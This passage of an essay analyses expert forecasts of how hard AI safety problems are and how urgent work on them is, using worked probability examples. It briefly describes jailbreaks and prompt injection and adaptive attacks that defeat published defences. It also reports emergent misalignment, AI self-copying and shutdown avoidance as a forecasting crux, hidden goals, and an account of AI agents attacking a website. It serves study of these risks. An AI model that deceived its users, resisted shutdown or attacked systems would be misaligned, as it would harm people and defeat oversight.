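### How hard the safety problems turned out to be

Records of the second error are much thinner. One of the few comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from the forecasting company Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the following years. Three measured capabilities. The fourth measured adversarial robustness, the ability of an image classifier to give the right answer after an attacker has changed a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Steinhardt compared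 the forecasts for June 2022 with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Capabilities improved faster than the forecasters expected, and robustness more slowly. If this were a general pattern, experts would be expecting powerful systems too late and underestimating how hard it is to make them reliable. But the robustness result comes from one benchmark over one year, and the forecast was only slightly off. Progress by a deadline also depends on effort as well as difficulty. Companies put enormous resources into language models that year, and robustness research attracted much less, so the slow progress on robustness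 doesn't prove that each researcher-year achieved less than forecasters had assumed.

Researchers have also failed to foresee some problems at all. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before publication did not anticipate this result.

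Their surprise shows a gap in researchers' understanding of training, but it doesn't measure difficulty, because a problem can be both unexpected and easy to fix. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's good behaviour. If the researchers who ran the earlier survey had also asked how many examples it would take to undo such damage, the answers could now be scored. The surprise also suggests that a list of known safety problems understates the total work, because some problems haven't been identified yet.

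Some of the work may also become cheaper. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI systems that carried out research themselves mitigated ten alignment failures. To test difficulty judgements against this result, we would need forecasts, made before the work began, of how many of the ten the systems could mitigate, by how much and at what cost. Without them, the result shows that those ten were manageable with that method, but not whether experts had expected them to be harder. People can also easily say afterwards that a solved problem was never very hard.

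Such forecasts would be easy to collect. Before starting on a set of safety problems, a laboratory could describe each one to fifty outside researchers, state the budget and ask for the probability of success. It would have to publish the whole list in advance so that problems it later fails to solve aren't left out. The results still wouldn't show whether the methods work on far more capable models.

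### Predictions about near-term harm

Near-term judgements are easier to check, but they have often been wrong too. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, would be "largely eliminated by 2025", but they weren't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote that even the best models still produced them. They argued that the usual tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know", so developers have a reason to train models that guess. If so, part of the remedy is to persuade the field to change its tests, which a forecaster looking at technical progress would easily miss.

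Suleyman didn't say what error rate would count as "largely eliminated", so his prediction can't be scored exactly. Models became more accurate in many uses, but their legal citations still needed checking in 2025.

Many people also feared that AI-generated falsehoods would disrupt the elections of 2024. That January, respondents to the World Economic Forum's risk survey ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years. After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political content made with AI. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers had rated. Meta benefits from this finding, and fact-checkers can't count fakes that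 nobody noticed, but there is little sign that AI changed a major election result.

Fears about convincing fakes seem to have been exaggerated, at least for 2024, but they were about how likely and how severe the harm would be. Nobody had found a way to stop people from making the fakes, so those who said the problem would be hard to solve may have been right even if they overestimated the damage it would do that year.

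The security of language models is a better test of difficulty judgements, because people who publish a defence say how well it works and others can then attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The creators of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

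The creators had underestimated the difficulty, and a distant horizon can't be the reason, because they were judging present models and could run the tests themselves. They had mostly tested their defences against fixed attacks, but real attackers adapt. Developers have since made some attacks much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that its experts needed hours instead of minutes to find a general jailbreak for one well-defended model, although they had found one for every system they tested. This is progress against casual misuse, but it is less reassuring about AI agents that handle private email and read pages written by strangers. How close the problem looks to being solved depends on how much risk is acceptable.

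### The cases that nobody can score

Checking experts' difficulty judgements only against solved problems is misleading, because the hardest problems are the most likely to be left out. Suppose an expert predicts that each of ten safety problems will take five years, and they really take one, two, three and so on up to ten years. After five years, researchers have solved five of them, in an average of three years, so the expert seems to have overestimated the difficulty by two years. But the average for all ten is 5.5 years, so the expert slightly underestimated it. Buehler and colleagues' average for thesis students had the same flaw, since it left out the four who still hadn't finished.

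The remedy is to keep unsolved problems in the calculation. If a problem is still unsolved after five years, we know that it takes more than five years to solve. Medical statisticians have long used the same kind of partial information about patients who are still alive when a study ends. Questions with deadlines also help, because "Will researchers solve this by 2028?" can be answered once the deadline passes, even if they fail.

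But deadlines don't remove the bias completely, because questions about the near future resolve first. Most of the tournament's questions were still open when the organisers reviewed it in 2025. The same pattern appears on ForecastBench, a test of how well people and AI models forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the test's questions have resolved, and that those tend to have the shortest time horizons. The natural way to look for a horizon effect in real forecasts would be to compare experts' records on near-term and long-term problems, but almost no long-term record is available yet.

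Many difficulty judgements can't be scored even in principle, because they compare a world with countermeasures to a world without them, and only one of these will exist. Forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. At most one of these conditions will come true, so nobody will be able to check the fivefold difference directly.

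Rare events take a very long time to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. Take the two yearly risks in the biological study, 0.3% and 1.5%. Each year without such an epidemic favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. To favour it by 10 to 1 would take

$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(0.997/0.985)} \approx 190$$

quiet years. For human extinction the record can only ever point one way, since nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. In every record that survives, whoever gave the lowest probability has the best score, whether or not the risk was real.

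Estimates are also unstable when no feedback corrects them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites an earlier survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

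The wording of a deadline question can also leave out the event people care about. LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

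### What evidence by 2030 would change

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for events that could soon show who is right about long-term AI risk, in a study published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic 80.

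The two groups hardly converged. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, down from 25%, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%, up from 0.10%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

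The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions, mostly with answers by 2030, that would change their minds. For a crux $C$ and a catastrophe $U$, a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Karger said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. By the formula, their estimate should fall only to 0.09% if there is no such finding, so they expected to learn almost nothing by 2030.

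The answer to this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic by 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The gap would narrow mainly if there were no such finding, because the concerned participants would worry less if AI progressed for years without showing these abilities. Progress on many capabilities and AI's economic effects in the next few years, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes. So the large errors about benchmark scores give neither side much reason to change its view of the risk.

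The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so their best questions concerned lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, which bear more directly on difficulty. A clear success in alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views, since few sceptics had been worried about alignment by 2100.

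Much of the disagreement was about dates. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. This suggests that the sceptics were not confident that people would solve the problem, and mostly expected it to arrive centuries later. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to test that expectation.

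## Working out urgency from difficulty and timing

The urgency of work on a future danger, meaning how much is lost by starting later, depends on how long the work will take and how long there is before the danger arrives. An expert who judges one of these well can still get the urgency wrong by misjudging the other.

### Racing a deadline

Suppose a team wants to develop a reliable way of finding hidden goals in AI models. The deadline is the day when developers build models that could do catastrophic damage if they had such goals. The work may take 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The deadline may be 6, 12 or 18 years away, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Assume for now that the two are independent. If $W$ is the duration of the work, $T$ the time until the deadline and $s$ the delay before the team starts, then

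$$P(\text{in time}) = \sum_w P(W = w)\, P(T \ge s + w)$$

| Duration of the work | Probability | In time if the team starts now | In time if it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| 10 years | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 years | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 60% | 42.5% |

The urgency of the work, for a delay of three years, is the difference of 17.5 percentage points.

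Now suppose that the team starts at once but has understated the work by a third, so that it takes 7.5, 15 or 30 years. The chance of finishing in time is then 42.5%, the same as if the team had wasted three years. It is also 42.5% if the team was right about the work but the deadline comes a third sooner, after 4, 8 or 12 years. The students studied by Buehler and colleagues took about 1.6 times as long over their theses as they had predicted, and multiplying the team's estimates by 1.6 also gives 42.5%. If distance in time alone made experts understate work this much, the horizon effect would be a serious problem for anyone setting priorities.

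Harder work isn't always more urgent, because a delay matters only if it moves the finish from before a possible deadline to after it. A two-year project could start three years late and still beat the earliest deadline. The same delay makes no difference to a 20-year project, because it would miss every deadline anyway.

Three possible dates are too few for a real calculation, because the result changes in jumps. A team that had understated the work by a third and started three years late would still have a 42.5% chance, but one more day of delay would cut it to 22.5%. Surveys should collect enough points from each expert to draw a smooth curve.

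### Harm that is already happening

Fraud with cloned voices has no deadline, since it is already doing damage. Suppose it costs a country $100 million a year until a project ends it, and the project has the same possible durations of 5, 10 and 20 years. The average duration is 11.5 years, so the fraud costs $1.15 billion before it ends. Starting the project three years late adds three years of fraud, or $300 million, which brings the total to $1.45 billion.

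The $300 million cost of a three-year delay doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. If the project actually takes 50% longer, the total loss rises to about $1.7 billion, but the delay still adds $300 million. The same is true if the project reduces fraud gradually, because the delay postpones the whole decline by three years. If fraud is growing, difficulty does affect the cost of waiting, because a longer project ends when each additional year of fraud costs more.

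A funder who has to choose between the two projects can't compare 17.5 percentage points with $300 million directly. The funder also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if the team misses its deadline, and how much damage it would do. Suppose the answers are 10% and $100 billion. The delay then costs

$$0.175 \times 0.10 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$1.75\text{ billion}$$

in expectation, nearly six times as much as the delay to the fraud project. But if finding hidden goals takes 500 people and stopping the fraud takes 50, starting now saves $3.5 million per person on hidden goals and $6 million per person on fraud. If the funder can find other projects as good as the one on fraud, it should do those first. A comparison of urgency that leaves out any of these figures is incomplete, and the experts who know how hard a problem is may not know the others.

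### Which work to do first

The philosopher Toby Ord explained in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) why some kinds of work on a large problem may be worth postponing even if the problem as a whole is urgent.

His reason for waiting is that people see a danger less clearly the further away it is, which he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another danger was greater, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Someone who starts later knows more about the danger and may have better tools.

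Ord also gave four reasons for doing some work early. It is better to correct a mistaken direction before putting years of effort into it. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. Money can earn a return and supporters can recruit other supporters, so an hour spent early on growing a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to be done in successive stages, so adding people at the end can't replace an early start. He was least sure about the last reason, because the business examples he knew of covered only a couple of years.

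He concluded that people should begin by choosing a direction and building resources, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, and that efforts to grow or to improve direction could be worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses, and he allowed for exceptions, such as early research needed to find out whether a risk is real or to attract other researchers to it.

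Ord's conclusion depended on how much time he expected to have. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. A movement that grows by 10% a year becomes almost eleven times as large in 25 years, but only 1.2 times as large in two years. Someone who accepts all of Ord's reasoning but expects the danger in 2028 should therefore do specific research now.

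### "Hard, but no more valuable to work on today"

Respondents to ESPAI mostly rated Russell's problem as harder than other problems in AI, but not as more valuable to work on today. Whether these answers are consistent depends on what else a respondent believes.

A respondent can consistently rate a problem as difficult but not urgent if they think there is time to spare, for example because the work takes five years and the deadline is at least twelve years away. The two ratings are also consistent if the respondent thinks the work can't be finished in time however early it starts, although that respondent ought to be interested in postponing the deadline.

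A respondent may also expect the work to become easier. In the example with the three deadlines, suppose better tools will halve the time needed for any work that starts three years from now. If the team waited until then, it would finish 5.5, 8 or 13 years from today, and its chance of success would rise from 60% to 75%, so it should wait. If the tools saved only a tenth of the time, waiting would reduce the chance to 52.5%. Expecting the work to become easier is therefore a good reason to wait only if the time saved is likely to exceed the time spent waiting.

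Judgments of urgency are mistaken if they come from comparing two averages. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task within 24 years. If Russell's problem took 20 years to solve, researchers could not count on having four years to spare, because in many of the cases where machines reached that level within 24 years, they would do so before the work was finished. Waiting for better tools is also a mistake if the slow parts of the work, such as training people, could start without them.

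AI Impacts could find out which respondents are making a mistake by also asking them how long the work would take if it started now, how long it would take if it started in five years, and how likely advanced AI is to arrive by each of several dates.

### How long there is

Forecasts of the deadline now differ by more than twenty years. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, an AI company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

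Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of this below 4%. Their model may have been badly wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

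In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Anyone who uses such forecasts to set priorities would need to redo the urgency calculation when the forecasts change.

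Others who take short deadlines seriously are less confident. For example, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave much later dates. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. The panel's definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These forecasts suggest a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts seem to have thought it would more likely arrive later or not at all.

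Definitions explain little of this gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone, being better than top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as the panel's. Some of the gap arises because the panel answered before METR's report. The panel had also underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, so its date is probably too late. But even a date ten years earlier would be more than a decade after the AI Futures Project's.

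### Short deadlines or a broad range

Suppose a funder thinks a deadline is equally likely to be one year or 24 years away. A six-month project is certain to meet the deadline if it starts now, but has only a 50% chance if it starts in a year. A ten-year project has a 50% chance either way. The six-month project is therefore more urgent, even though the ten-year project may be far more important.

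Part of the case for concentrating on short deadlines is that few people are working on the problem now, so an extra person probably makes more difference than they would in ten years, when many others may have joined. It is also easier to plan for a world with today's companies, governments and types of model than for one that nobody can picture. Work aimed at a short deadline also often remains useful if the deadline comes later. A safeguard built for 2027 may still help in 2035, whereas a training programme whose first graduates start work in 2032 can't help in 2027.

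The case for planning across a broad range is that slow projects, such as founding a research field, can achieve much more if there is time for them. Let $p$ be the chance that the deadline comes before a slow project pays off, and suppose that the project is worth $m$ times as much as the best quick one if it does pay off. The slow project is better when

$$(1 - p)\,m > 1$$

If $m$ is 2, the slow project is worth 1.4 times as much as the quick one when $p$ is 30%, but only 0.4 times as much when $p$ is 80%. Two funders who agree about the merits of both projects can therefore choose differently because they expect different deadlines.

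Focusing only on 2027 has other drawbacks. Different companies may lead the field by 2035, so a plan that depends on today's leaders may be useless by then. People who predict a catastrophe in 2027 may also be ignored in 2030 if it hasn't happened.

thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it has no fallback for a later deadline. A single researcher can rarely meet both conditions, but a funder with many grants can support some quick projects and some slow ones. How to divide the money depends mainly on $p$ and $m$, and people who argue about short and long timelines often state a view on $p$ but leave out $m$.

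### Whether AI will shorten the work

The calculations so far assume that how long the work takes is independent of the deadline. But AI systems that can do research could speed up both safety work and the arrival of dangerous models.

The team in the earlier example had a 60% chance of finishing in time. If AI triples the team's speed during the last two years before the deadline, the team does six years' work in those two years, and its chance rises to 85%. But if AI also brings the deadline forward by a third, the chance falls back to 60%.

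Expected help from AI isn't necessarily a reason to start later, either. If the deadline stays the same and the team starts three years late, its chance of meeting the deadline falls from 85% to 60%. That is a drop of 25 percentage points, compared with 17.5 without AI's help, because the help makes more of the possible durations short enough to meet a deadline.

Some work can't go faster however capable the AI is. If a share $f$ of the work can go $k$ times as fast, a project of $w$ years takes

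$$w\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{k}\right)$$

years. A ten-year project of which 40% consists of trials in real use and the passing of laws will take at least four years. This is a stronger version of Ord's point about stages that have to follow one another, and it suggests that people should start the slow stages first.

People also may not be able to trust AI help with safety research, because the systems that can do the most of it will be among the most dangerous if they have hidden goals. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, AI systems mitigated ten alignment failures. This is evidence that such help is possible, but not that it will be enough for systems far more capable than people.

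### "An extra year or two"

Developers can also postpone the deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He believed that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

This judgement of urgency also implies a judgement of difficulty. In the example with the three deadlines, one more year leaves the team's chance at 60%, but two more years raise it to 75%. Extra time helps only if it lets people finish something useful that would otherwise come too late. Someone who expects a large benefit from a year or two must think that much of the necessary work could be done in about that time.

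Amodei also thought the deadline was close. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That January, he had argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. If it was two years away, an extra year or two would roughly double the time left in September.

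He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak to deceive or act coherently in the world, and he compared using them to study alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument, with the conclusion that the time for specific research has now come. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he proposed for the extra time: better day-to-day security and monitoring, alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside models), and testing.

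In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from the end of November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". He still opposed a pause, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His opposition therefore depends partly on how hard he thinks it is to make AI safe, and an AI company has an obvious interest in believing that it can be done.

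Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help in safety research. He doesn't think anyone is just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The two men agree that the deadline is near, so their disagreement over a pause comes partly from how much work they think is needed. They also disagree about China. Lifland thinks the United States' lead is much too short for such a long slowdown, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

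The measures Amodei proposed may delay advanced AI by less than a year. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Lifland calculated that those six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.
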